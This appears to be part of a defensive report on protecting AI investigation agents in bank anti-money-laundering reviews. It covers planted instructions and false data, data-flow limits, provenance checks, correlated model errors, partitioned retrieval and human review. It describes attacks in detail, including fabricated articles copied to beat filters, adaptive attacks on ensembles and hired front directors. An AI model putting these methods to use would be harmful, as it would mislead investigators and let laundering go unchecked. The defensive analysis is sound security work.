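Limits on actions are the strongest of the three kinds of defence, judged by how hard they make things for the attacker. They leave little to gain from a successful injection, and rewording it doesn't get around a rule that doesn't depend on wording. The attacker has to find a gap in the rules or corrupt someone who can change them. But these limits remove only the gains that come from the agent's actions, and a launderer who wants an alert closed may not need the agent to act.

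### Protecting actions and protecting conclusions

OpenAI describes an attack as a path from a source, where the attacker can influence the system, to a sink, an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong hands, such as sending data to a stranger. A defender who can't close every source can guard the sinks. In an investigation, however, the most important sink is the recommendation, and the agent is supposed to base its recommendation on evidence that the customer can influence. The limits therefore protect a bank much better against some aims than others:

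| What the attacker wants | What a limit can do | What the attacker can still try |
|---|---|---|
| Release a payment or unfreeze an account | Give the agent no tool for it | Mislead a person who can do it |
| Learn about the investigation | Block connections to addresses found in documents | Watch the log of a site the agent has good reason to visit |
| Change other case files | Let the agent write only to the current case | Get a false claim into the current case and wait for a later search to find it |
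| Get the alert closed | Don't let the agent close alerts | Supply evidence that makes closing look right |
| Direct suspicion at a rival | Very little | Publish a false accusation |

David C passes on the rule that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A customer can't close an alert on their own account, so an agent that has just read the customer's invoice shouldn't be able to either. It may still recommend closing the alert, since the customer may also ask for that. McKinsey's proposed agents, which run cases from alert to closure, would break this rule in almost every case.

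*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) measures how far CaMeL protects an agent from false data. Its researchers planted misleading values instead of instructions in AgentDojo's documents and messages. They also extended CaMeL's policies to cover the agent's final answer as well as its actions:

| Version of CaMeL | Success of planted data |
|---|---|
| No defence | 49.1% |
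| Planner and quarantined model, no policy | 25.0% |
| With policies on where data may go | 23.1% |
| Strict, which also tracks indirect influence | 0% |

Indirect influence matters a great deal in an investigation. Suppose the program makes the agent recommend closing the alert if the contract describes furniture sales. The recommendation then depends completely on the contract, although it contains none of the contract's words. The strict version of CaMeL tracks such dependence, so it can block an answer that rests on untrusted data.

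A bank couldn't use that rule as it stands, because nearly everything that could explain the forty payments comes from the importer, the buyer or the web. If the agent's recommendation couldn't depend on any of these sources, it would have little to consult except the ledger. The researchers say that complete policies are much harder to write for real systems than for a benchmark.

A system that handles planted instructions can still be misled by false facts. For example, the fact-checker STEEL keeps raw documents away from the final decision, but altered facts in a single document misled it far more than planted instructions did.

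Architecture can still help protect the agent's conclusions in smaller ways. A worker that returns only names, dates and amounts leaves out the urgent tone and impressive titles that make false stories more convincing. Ordinary code can then compare those values with the ledger and the company register, and text in the contract cannot make it skip the comparison. To get past these checks, the launderer needs a contract that agrees with records they don't control, which is harder than writing a persuasive paragraph.

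The bank can also use CaMeL's tags to label a recommendation instead of blocking it. The agent might recommend closing the importer's alert and add that the recommendation depends on a contract from the customer and a website the buyer owns. The investigator would then know which two items to check first, but would still have to find out whether the contract is genuine.

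## Checking where evidence comes from

To find out whether the importer's contract is genuine, an investigator has to check who issued it, whether anyone has altered it since, and whether what it says is true. Provenance is verifiable information about who produced a piece of evidence and whether it was altered, so the investigator can use it to check the first two but not the third.

The usual tool is a digital signature. The signer's software calculates a short code from the document and signs the code with a secret key. If anyone edits a single character of the document, the code changes. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text. If the importer and the foreign buyer both sign a contract for sofas that nobody will ever make, both signatures are valid. They stop either company from changing the price later or denying that it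 signed, but they don't show that the sofas exist.

### What email authentication achieved

Email originally let a sender put any address in the "From" line. Three systems now make this much harder:

- **SPF** lets the owner of a domain, such as a bank's, publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them. Forwarded mail can fail the check, because the forwarding server isn't on the list.
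- **DKIM** has the sending server sign each message. The receiver checks the signature with a public key that the domain publishes.
- **DMARC** ties these checks to the address the reader sees, and lets the domain's owner say what receivers should do with messages that fail. The internet's standards body issued a new version in May 2026, according to *IETF publishes updated DMARC specification* (2026).

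Spammers adopted SPF almost immediately, since they only had to buy a domain and publish a correct list of the servers allowed to send its mail. The email security firm CipherTrust, in *Spammers Are Also Adopting SPF Standard* (2004), found that spam was three times as likely to pass the check as to fail it.

Mori, Takahashi and colleagues, in *How is E-mail Sender Authentication Used and Misused?* (2011), examined a month of mail to a company network, almost four million messages. Their counts show how much a pass was worth:

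| SPF result | Messages | Share that was spam |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 1,273,994 | 14% |
| Failed outright | 110,867 | 77% |
| Sender's domain had no valid list | 2,269,749 | 52% |
| All messages, including less definite results | 3,974,819 | 39% |

A pass was therefore evidence that a message was legitimate, but about one passing message in seven was still spam. More than a fifth of the messages that failed outright were legitimate, probably because of forwarding. The network had blocked many suspicious senders before the count began, so these figures understate the amount of spam.

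Some spammers authorised every address on the internet, so that any hijacked computer could send mail for their domain. Mori and colleagues point out that this exposed them, because honest companies have no reason to do it. Other spammers listed the servers of Google and similar companies to look respectable.

Authentication works well against forged addresses, but fraudsters can deceive people without forging an address. In a public collection of phishing emails that *PiMRef* (2025) examined, only 10 percent forged the sender's address. The rest relied on methods that authentication doesn't detect, such as claiming to be a bank in a message sent from an unrelated domain.

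The larger benefit was that receivers could keep a record of each sender's behaviour. Taylor's *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (2006) describes how a webmail provider used authentication to identify the sending domain and then scored its reputation. Without authentication, a spammer could use a bank's domain to benefit from its good reputation, and complaints about the spam would count against the bank. eWeek argued that spammers who authenticated their mail were helping the people trying to stop them.

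Spammers responded by buying domains and abandoning them before a bad reputation could hurt them. The Japanese internet provider IIJ says this has made lists of bad domains less effective, which favours lists of known good ones. An investigative agent needs the same caution about the foreign buyer's website, because a lack of complaints about a month-old domain is no reason to trust it.

### How trust spreads through links

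Search engines had a similar problem. They ranked pages partly by how many other pages linked to them, so spammers created thousands of pages that linked to the one they wanted to promote. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen proposed a defence in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (2004). People check a small set of seed pages by hand, and trust spreads from these through links, on the assumption that good pages seldom link to spam.

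In the following example, each page passes on 85 percent of its trust, split equally among the pages it links to. A newspaper is the only seed.

| Page | Linked from | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Checked by hand | 1.00 |
| Trade association | Newspaper | 0.43 |
| University | Newspaper | 0.43 |
| Furniture maker | Trade association and university | 0.54 |
| Student's blog | University | 0.18 |
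| Shell company | 1,000 spam pages | 0 |

The newspaper divides a trust score of 0.85 between the trade association and the university. The association passes 0.36 to the furniture maker, the only site it links to, and the university passes 0.18 each to the furniture maker and the blog. The thousand spam pages have no trust to pass on, so the spammer would gain nothing by creating another thousand.

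The researchers used 178 seed sites to score about 31 million sites, which they ranked and divided into twenty groups. When they checked a sample by hand, they found no spam in the top five groups. With ordinary link ranking, almost a fifth of the second-highest group was spam.

Spammers then looked for ways to get links from trusted pages. If the student sells the shell company the only link on the blog, the shell's trust rises from 0 to 0.15. If a hacker adds a link to the trade association's page, the shell's trust rises to 0.18. Spammers also bought expired domains that still had links from reputable sites, and posted links on forums, as Eliminalia's promoters did at a community college. Terakeet's profiles of its clients also benefited from being on trusted sites, those of universities and charities, which published them willingly.

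TrustRank favoured pages with links from trusted sites, which spammers had to buy or steal because they could no longer rely on links they made themselves for almost nothing. An agent could likewise give more weight to a company that established firms link to. But a firm that sold the link, or didn't notice it had been planted, may never have checked the company, so the link is weak evidence that the company does any business.

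### False filings at the British company register

Banks use company registers to check what customers tell them, but a register may publish what customers told it without checking. Companies House, the British register, long carried a notice that it did not verify the accuracy of filings. In a survey for Which?'s *Getting Companies House in order*, 29 percent of more than 1,400 members wrongly thought Companies House checked directors' identity documents. Fraudsters registered hundreds of clones of restaurants and their chefs, according to Biometric Update's *UK business registry says yes chef to hundreds of cloned IDs*.

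Since March 2024, new powers have let the register clean up some of this. By May 2026 it had removed 145,000 company addresses, 115,000 officers' addresses and 73,000 incorporation documents because it suspected they had been used without consent, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House’s identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026).

Since 18 November 2025, new directors of UK companies have had to prove their identity before taking office. People who control a new company have 14 days after it is formed to do so, and existing directors and owners had about a year. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) says that around 90 percent of live companies have complied, and that the checks led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data. These figures don't measure how much fraud the checks prevented.

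The best available clue about fraud is *Extent of UK Director fraud could be greater than previously thought*, by Shareflo, a company that sells software for managing shares. It looked at annual statements, which a company can't file until all its directors have verified their identity. The number of companies whose statements were between one and twelve months late rose by 138.5 percent in a year. Shareflo found 33,675 newly late companies with at least one director who showed no sign of having been verified. Some of these directors may not exist, but others may be slow, abroad or finished with the business, and Shareflo says its data doesn't prove fraud at any particular company.

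The checks also have gaps. Spotlight on Corruption notes that the government has not set a date for extending them to limited partnerships or to companies that act as directors of other companies. The maximum fine is only £2,000.

A real person can also pass the check and then lend their name to somebody else. Tax Policy Associates' *How criminals use “muppets” to commit corporate fraud* (2025) predicted that fraudsters would turn to such people once invented directors became harder to register. It found a Facebook post offering people £450 a time, up to four times, for what turned out to be fronting companies in a tax fraud. One woman, who would have had no trouble proving her identity, had held positions in 23 companies, usually for a few months before a resident of the Philippines replaced her.

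Even a genuine register entry may not come from the company it describes. Neidle (2026), in *Companies House flaw exposed five million directors and enabled company hijacking*, revealed a fault that had existed for five months. A logged-in user could reach another company's private page by starting to file for that company and then pressing the browser's back button a few times. Companies House confirmed that users could have filed false accounts or changes of director, but said it had no confirmed reports that anyone had. If someone did, an agent that downloaded the entry from the official site would have correctly identified Companies House as the publisher but wrongly assumed that the company had filed it.

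### Signed documents, photos and identities

Several newer systems attach signatures to the kinds of evidence that banks read, but each is weak where it relies on something the signature doesn't cover.

Companies can digitally sign PDF contracts and invoices, but the signature is useful only if the reader's software checks it correctly. In 2019, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum showed that they could change a signed document without triggering a warning in 21 of the 22 desktop PDF viewers they tested. Developers fixed those faults, but an agent that reads only the extracted text never checks the signature, so ordinary code should check it before the model sees the document.

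Content credentials, which follow a standard called C2PA, attach a signed history to a photo, video or other file. The history can show which device made the file and any edits made in software that supports the standard. Google's Pixel 10 phones have added credentials to their photos since 2025. Nikon revoked its certificates that year after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign a picture it hadn't taken. A fraudster can also take an authentic photo of somebody else's warehouse with a working camera and present the warehouse as their own. Missing credentials mean little, because many websites strip them when users upload a file.

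Digital identity wallets let people present government-signed credentials from their phones. A 2024 EU law requires every member state to offer one by the end of 2026 and banks to accept them about a year later. The wallets should make forged identity documents much less useful, but fraudsters could still hire people with genuine wallets, as they already hire directors. A fault in the technology can also affect a whole country. In 2017, Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 750,000 identity cards because their chips had created weak cryptographic keys.

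For companies, the closest equivalent is the verifiable legal entity identifier, a signed version of a 20-character code that financial firms use. It can prove that a named person holds a particular role at a particular company. Only about three million of the unsigned codes exist worldwide, while the British register alone lists 5.5 million companies. The organisations that issue the codes check applicants against company registers, so a valid credential can contain false information from a company's filing.

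### What honest customers without credentials would lose

A bank might too readily treat missing credentials as a sign of guilt. According to Solicitors Journal's *Companies House and the architecture of financial crime*, professionals are expected to ask why a director remains unverified and whether this indicates wrongdoing.

Many honest people would fail such a test. Companies House says the register's online check requires a passport, a driving licence or one of a few residence documents, and people without them have to use another route. Law Debenture's *Companies House and ECCTA* reports that during the introduction of the checks, only 47 percent of directors had included their codes in the annual filing, and 55 percent of these filings arrived on time. Far fewer than half of British directors are criminals, so many of those who left out their codes must have been honest.

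Suppose that 50 of 1,000 companies with alerts launder money. If 40 percent of the launderers and 10 percent of the honest companies lack verified directors, the agent finds 20 launderers and 95 honest companies without them. More than four-fifths of the companies without verified directors are therefore honest. Having verified directors doesn't prove a company is honest either, since 30 of the 885 companies that have them are launderers, or 3.4 percent, compared with 5 percent of all 1,000 companies.

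A bank can reduce the harm by accepting other proof, such as a phone call to a trading partner on a number the customer didn't supply. Checking other proof takes staff time, so customers with credentials would still get faster decisions, and small foreign businesses would probably wait longest.

### Evidence that can only count against the customer

A stricter rule against false reassurance would let anything the customer could have written raise suspicion but never lower it. Similarly, in American courts, one side can use the other's earlier statements against it but usually can't offer its own as proof.

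To apply the rule, the agent scores the case twice, first using only evidence that the customer couldn't have written, then using all the evidence. The bank keeps the higher score. If the importer's first score is 0.7 out of 1, no invoice, website or planted instruction can bring the result below 0.7.

This stops most of the attacks that aim to close an alert, including the shell company's invented history and a reassuring claim copied into an old case file. It doesn't stop suppression, because a report that has disappeared from Google is missing from both runs. It also doesn't stop launderers who make their payments look ordinary. Customers choose their own payments, so the rule, applied literally, would also exclude much of the ledger. The bank has to exempt payments on the grounds that faking them costs money.

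The rule also disadvantages honest customers, whose innocent explanations usually come from their own documents. A bank can reduce this problem by using those documents as leads to outside records. Under the rule, an importer's shipping document can't lower suspicion, but it names a ship and a container, so the bank can look up the carrier's own record of that container and count that as evidence in the customer's favour. A freelance translator or somebody repaying a loan to a cousin may have no outside records to offer, and a person would have to decide every such case.

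A more serious objection is that the rule helps anyone who wants to frame a rival. If an anonymous page accused the importer of fraud, the importer's score would rise, and its reply wouldn't count because the importer wrote it.

The answer is to apply the same suspicion to accusers. Evidence shouldn't move the conclusion in a direction that its possible author wants:

| Who could have written it | Can it lower suspicion? | Can it raise suspicion? |
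|---|---|---|
| Only the customer, as with a signed contract | No | Yes |
| Anyone, as with an anonymous page or an incoming payment's reference | No | Not until something else supports it |
| A party with no stake in the case, as with a carrier or a court | Yes | Yes |

Provenance helps here because it shows which row applies. A rival can send the importer two cents with an incriminating payment reference, but can't sign a contract with the importer's key. Under this version, an anonymous accusation can only make the agent look for supporting evidence. Attackers can still waste investigators' time with a flood of accusations, and the agent will sometimes fail to act on a lone whistleblower's true accusation because no other record supports it.

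### Ten articles from one press release

A source should count as "something else" that supports a claim only if it could have contradicted the claim. Suppose an article about the buyer's warehouse is three times as likely to appear if the warehouse exists as if it doesn't. Ten articles by reporters who each checked for themselves would multiply the odds that it exists by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. If all ten copied one press release, they add nothing to the release, and together multiply the odds by at most three. If the buyer would have issued the release whether or not the warehouse existed, the articles hardly change the odds.

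Repeated searches can return the same source. One research agent that Zhang and colleagues studied retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. An agent that treated each retrieval as separate confirmation would have counted that video 11 times.

An agent can test for copying by splitting each article into overlapping runs of five words and counting the runs that appear in both. If two articles each contain 200 different runs and have 150 in common, they share 60 percent of the 250 different runs across both articles, far more than two separately written reports normally would. Shared mistakes are even better evidence, because two reporters are unlikely to misspell the same street in the same way. The agent can also compare publication dates, photos, domain registrations and the servers that host the sites.

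These tests can show that sources depend on each other, but not that they are independent. A language model can rewrite a press release ten ways for a few cents and leave no shared phrases. The agent therefore also has to check how each writer could have known what they reported. A local reporter who visited the warehouse could have seen that it was empty, but a trade site that publishes whatever companies send it could not. If the agent can't trace any article to someone who saw the warehouse, it should count all ten as one unverified claim by the buyer.

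### What each kind of proof costs an attacker

Provenance checks pass the test of attacker cost to very different degrees. The costs below are rough judgements, apart from the British fee and payment that Tax Policy Associates reported:

| What the agent checks | Cheapest way round it | Cost of each attempt |
|---|---|---|
| An authenticated email | Buy a new domain | A few dollars or less |
| A signed photo of the stock | Photograph somebody else's stock | A few hours |
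| A British company with a verified director | Hire a front | About £550: a £100 fee and £450 for the person |
| An invoice registered with the tax authority | Register a false one | Often tax on the invented sale, and a false declaration |
| The carrier's own record of a shipment | Ship real goods or bribe an employee | Probably thousands of dollars, or the risk that the employee talks |

Italy has sent most business invoices through its tax authority since 2019, so the fourth check is already possible in some countries.

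Identity checks are far more effective against fraud in bulk than against one well-funded case. A launderer who expects to make $50,000 from one closed alert won't be put off by a cost of £550. But a ring that needs 1,000 disposable companies would pay £450,000 for directors at the advertised rate. If each director stopped at four companies, the ring would also need to find 250 people, any of whom might talk to the police. Verified identities also let a bank see when the same person fronts several companies.

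When a fraudster is well funded, the strongest evidence is a record that someone else made at the time of the event. After the alert, the importer can still hire a director, sign a contract and photograph a warehouse, but it can't go back and ship sofas in March.

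## Splitting evidence among several models or runs

A bank that can't check a document at its source can still use an ensemble, which combines the answers of several models or runs into one. If every model reads the same evidence, the others can outvote one model's mistake, but a convincing false document can mislead them all. Giving each model a separate share of the evidence means that only some of them read the false document.

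### How ten votes can count as two

If three models are each right 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 89.6 percent of the time. The gain shrinks if the models tend to be wrong about the same cases. The error correlation, ρ, measures this tendency. It is 0 if their mistakes are independent and 1 if they always err together.

With *n* models whose votes have correlation ρ, the effective number of independent votes is *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). This follows from the variance of the average vote, which *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives as *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where *p* is each model's chance of being right. Without correlation, the last factor is 1, so correlation has the same effect on the variance as dividing the number of models by that factor.

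Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8 independent votes. A hundred such models count as 1.98, and adding more can never raise the total above 1 divided by the correlation, which here is 2.

Suppose a planted instruction makes each of two models recommend closing an alert 5 percent of the time, and the bank closes an alert only if both models recommend it. If the models err independently, the attack succeeds 0.25 percent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it succeeds 2.6 percent of the time (0.05² + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95), so adding the second model roughly halves the risk instead of dividing it by twenty.

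### How often language models err together

Researchers have measured this correlation on several tasks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked models how pairs of sentences relate. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, collected daily recommendations to buy or sell 24 US-listed stocks.

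| Source | Voters | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 of 10 |
| Kohli | Nine models from seven developers | 0.39 | 2.2 of 9 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 of 3 |
| Zhang | Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.96 | 1.03 of 3 |

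For comparison, the errors of human forecasters typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, according to *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports that five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones on a sorting task, which is a little closer to alert review.

Using better models doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated among leading models from different companies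 as among three versions of Gemini.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5 percent. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 gave the right answer, but the vote didn't always select it. Kohli tried weighting votes by accuracy, along with other established methods, but these closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the real panel and a panel of independent voters.

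Unanimous agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time. If equally accurate models had made their errors independently, their unanimous answers would have been right about 99.99 percent of the time.

Zhang's figure of 0.96 is extreme partly because the three models nearly always recommended buying. When all three gave a recommendation on the same stock in a calm market, they all recommended buying 97 percent of the time, so they were right or wrong together. The study covers one market and has a single author, but investigative agents could easily behave the same way. Most alerts are innocent, so three agents that almost always recommend closing them would look accurate and agree, but would miss the same launderers.

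Mixing strong and weak models makes their votes somewhat more independent. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger panel's majority was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on their own. A bank might therefore use the weaker models to flag cases for a closer look, without letting them outvote the stronger ones.

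### When voting helps the attacker

None of these tests included an attacker, and a good attack can make a majority vote less reliable than a single model. Voting improves reliability only if each model is more likely to be right than wrong, and all the models that Zhang and Stadie tested usually followed the fabricated article. If three models each have an 80 percent chance of accepting a false claim, a majority will accept it 89.6 percent of the time, even if their errors are independent.

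A bank does better if it requires all three models to agree before it closes an alert. The lie then succeeds 51 percent of the time if the models are independent, and more often if they are correlated. But this rule escalates a larger share of innocent cases. If each model independently escalates 10 percent of them, the bank escalates 27 percent.

Combining several weak defences has a poor record against attackers who adapt. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested a combination of three detectors that looked for images altered to fool a classifier. An attacker who knew the whole system could fool the classifier and all three detectors at once. This took 60 percent more distortion than fooling the unprotected classifier, but the changes were still too small to see. Images made to fool one detector also fooled another 18 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the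 pair.

Three years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 published defences by tuning an attack to each (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). Image attacks are easier to refine than text attacks, because software can calculate which small change to each pixel will help. But a fraudster with a copy of the bank's agent can test a document against every model in the ensemble before submitting it.

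### A wider search finds the planted article

Many agents working together may also be more likely to encounter false evidence. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading forecasting systems from their published descriptions. In the AIA Forecaster, ten agents each run up to six searches and make a forecast. A supervisor model then reads the forecasts and can search further. xAI's Grok system averages eight separate forecasts, each with its own searches.

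On the same 60 stock questions, a single search found the fabricated article in 17 percent of runs. At least one agent found it in 88 percent of AIA runs, and the searches for at least one forecast found it in 90 percent of Grok runs. Even if ten agents each ran only one search, with an independent 17 percent chance of finding the article, at least one would find it 84 percent of the time (1 − 0.83¹⁰). These searches used a small, fixed archive, so exposure on the open web could differ.

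The article influenced the larger systems less once they had found it. When the researchers made sure that each system read the article, AIA reversed 54 percent of opposing stock forecasts, compared with 80 percent for a single search with the same models. Most of the improvement came from each agent reading more, which made the article one of about 22 passages instead of one of five. Averaging the ten agents' forecasts added little. With Grok 4.20 as the model, AIA reversed 96 percent.

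The balance between more exposure and less influence depended on the subject. When the systems searched for themselves on political questions, AIA reversed 63 percent of opposing forecasts, Grok's system 74 percent and the single search 31 percent. On the stock questions, AIA and the single search both reversed 33 percent, although most of the single search's reversals were random variation.

In 29 percent of attacked runs, AIA's supervisor wrote that the event rested on a single news-agency report or was missing from other coverage. But it could replace the agents' average only if it was highly confident in its own forecast, and it had no rule for acting on doubt about a source. It overrode the average in only 10 of 300 runs in which the researchers supplied the article, and in 15 of 180 runs in which the system did its own searching. Of those 15 changes, 11 moved the forecast in the direction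 the article supported.

Zhang and Stadie suggest a rule that discounts any event with only one source, but they haven't tested it. A bank could write a similar rule in ordinary code, so that the agent can't recommend closing an alert if its explanation depends on one unconfirmed article.

Banks can't avoid exposure simply by searching less. A wider search is also one of the best remedies for suppression.

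### One reader for each part of the evidence

Partitioned retrieval splits the evidence into parts, gets one answer from each, and combines the answers. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) used this idea to build RobustRAG, the first defence with a mathematical guarantee for free-text answers that rely on retrieved documents.

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question separately from each of ten search results, two of which the attacker controls. If six of the eight genuine pages support answer A and two support answer B, the attacker can add at most two votes to B, so A still wins by six votes to four. This guarantee holds whatever the attacker's pages contain, including planted instructions, and even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

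Free-text answers are harder to count because two models may word the same answer differently. RobustRAG can extract the keywords from each answer, keep those that appear in enough answers, and ask the model to write a final answer from these alone. On a set of questions about recent news, it answered 71 percent correctly without an attack. A proof guarantees that it would answer at least 38 percent correctly under any attack within a chosen limit. In practice, it cut the success rate of two known attacks from over 90 percent to about 10 percent.

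Most of the tests assumed one malicious page in ten, and the method can succeed only if useful genuine pages outnumber malicious ones. Newer work often makes a similar assumption. *PRA-RAG* (2026) combines answers from several small samples of the retrieved texts, and its tests normally poison one text in eight.

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, keep more of the original text. Their method works in four steps:

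1. A model answers the question separately from each document.
2. A second, smaller model checks every pair of answers for contradictions.
3. The software finds the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If two groups are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked search results.
4. The main model reads the documents in that group and writes the final answer.

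If three pages name one owner of the foreign furniture buyer and two name another, the method keeps those three pages. If the split is two against two, it keeps the pair that includes the top search result.

Shen and colleagues proved that the chance of their method keeping any malicious document becomes very small as the number of documents grows, provided that at most a fifth are malicious and the contradiction checker rarely errs. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, they asked for short biographies and planted an instruction in the last of ten documents. Their method's average quality score was 79 out of 100, compared with 61 for RobustRAG and 10 for a system with no defence. With 50 documents, the method still performed reasonably well when 40 percent were malicious.

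The method assumes that high-ranked pages are more reliable and that false pages conflict with genuine ones, and both assumptions are less reliable for an obscure company. The first search result about a small foreign furniture dealer may be the dealer's own website, so a high rank shows little about reliability. If no genuine page discusses the dealer's warehouse, an invented article about the warehouse contradicts nothing and stays in the group.

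### What happens when the attacker publishes more copies

Zhang and Stadie tested partitioned retrieval against their fabricated news. They randomly divided the archive into eight parts, had one run search each part, and took the median of the eight forecasts. The reversal rate fell from 82 percent when all eight runs saw the fabricated article to 14 percent when the article was in only one part.

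They also tested a filter that uses the forecasting model to check each passage separately and remove any it classifies as fabricated. The filter removed almost every fabricated article and cut the reversal rate from 74 to 23 percent.

Each defence failed against a simple change to the attack. When four articles reported the invented event from different angles, the reversal rate under partitioning rose from 15 to 38 percent. To get past the filter, the researchers changed one fact in a genuine article. The filter removed only 35 percent of these distorted articles, and they reversed 32 percent of opposing forecasts whether or not the filter was used.

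The researchers then ran the filter inside each of the eight parts. Four invented articles reversed only 11 percent of opposing forecasts, close to the 9 percent that reversed when the researchers reran the undefended ensemble. An attacker needed many copies of a distorted article to beat both defences.

Simple probability shows why copies matter. If each copy lands in a random part, the chance that a particular part has none of *m* copies is (7/8)^*m*. On average, the copies therefore reach 8 × (1 − (7/8)^*m*) parts. The table compares this calculation with the results for distorted articles:

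| Copies | Parts with a copy, calculated | Runs that found a copy | Runs with a copy left after filtering | Reversal rate, partitioning only | Reversal rate, both defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 11.5% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 16.7% | 7.1% |
| 8 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 18.5% | 14.3% |
| 16 | 7.1 | 5.4 | 3.1 | 25.9% | 17.9% |

Even with 16 copies, an average of only three runs in eight still had a copy after filtering, but this varied widely between questions. For 38 percent of questions, a copy survived in most of the eight runs, which is enough to move the median.

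The 16 copies beat the combined defence under a rule that Zhang and Stadie had set in advance. The evidence is fairly weak, because the test had only 42 questions and the 17.9 percent reversal rate was not clearly different from random variation. The defence did weaken as the number of copies grew, though, and extra copies cost very little. Zhang and Stadie didn't test more than 16 copies or let the attacker practise against the filter.

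### The price of the combined defence

The two defences also changed 29 percent of the ensemble's decisions when nobody was attacking it, compared with 9 percent from simply rerunning the undefended ensemble. The share of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62 to 76 percent, and the filter discarded 39 percent of the genuine passages.

Each forecast needed 48 model calls, whereas a single forecaster needs one. Forty of the calls checked passages, five in each of eight parts, and the other eight made the forecasts. For a bank, the extra calls may matter less than the lost evidence, because few reviewers would trust a conclusion if the investigator had thrown away two-fifths of the genuine news about a customer.

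Zhang and Stadie's version also requires control of the index, the searchable store from which the system retrieves. A bank can divide its own archive into eight parts and search each one, but it can't do this with Google's index. It can still split the results of a web search, as RobustRAG does, though that helps only if the results include enough genuine pages.

### What an AML team could split

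An AML team could apply partitioning to some of its evidence, but a random split would often be a poor choice:

| Evidence | Who controls the index | A sensible way to split it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed cases | The bank | By the original source of each claim, so that notes based on one website stay together |
| A licensed news archive | The bank, if it holds a copy | By publisher, with near-identical articles in the same part |
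| The customer's documents | The bank | Not at all, since one author may have written them all |
| Web pages | The search engine | After the search, by the owner of each site |
| The ledger | The bank | Not at all |

The ledger has to stay whole because suspicious patterns often appear only across many payments. If the bank randomly divided the importer's forty payments into eight parts, each reader would see about five, and possibly none of them would find anything unusual.

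Grouping evidence by its likely author would make copies much less useful. Sixteen articles from one publisher would all go into one part and get one vote. An attacker would then need several publishers that the bank couldn't connect. Zhang and Stadie propose isolating sources this way but haven't tested it. The bank would also have to identify the real owner of each site.

### How a vote can bury a true report

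Partitioning limits the influence of any small group of documents, whether true or false. The adverse media on a launderer is often a single true report among many harmless pages, particularly if the launderer has paid to remove or bury other reports.

Suppose the bank divides a customer's press coverage into eight parts. Seven contain harmless articles and lead to a risk score of 0.05, while the eighth contains a detailed report of a fraud conviction and leads to a score of 0.9. The median is 0.05, the same as it would be without the report. If the other pages lead the model to answer that the customer is low-risk, the report contradicts the largest consistent group, and ReliabilityRAG removes it before the main model reads it.

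Zhang and Stadie measured a milder form of this problem. Partitioning reduced the system's response to a genuine new article by about a third. In a separate test, the filter removed 47 percent of genuine new articles.

The outcome depends heavily on the question the bank asks each reader. If it asks how risky the customer is, every harmless page can produce a vote for "low risk". If it asks whether the page reports a conviction, a page about the customer's charity work has no relevant answer. Both RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG let a reader answer "I don't know" and leave that answer out of the count. The one true report could then win the vote unopposed, but so could one false accusation. A launderer could also publish pages claiming that a court had cleared him, and each would count as a vote against the report.

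A safer rule would require agreement between several parts of the evidence, written by different authors, only before the agent recommends that the bank close an alert. A serious adverse report in any one part would be enough to make the agent check the source, but not to decide the case against the customer.

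## Human review, random audits and attack testing

FIS and Anthropic say that an investigator makes every decision, so the investigator could still catch an attack that got past the technical defences. How often investigators catch such attacks depends on what they read before approving the agent's recommendation.

### How readily reviewers accept a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated result and check it less carefully than one's own work. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that it leads people to follow wrong advice and miss problems the system didn't flag. A launderer who wants an alert closed can benefit from both mistakes.

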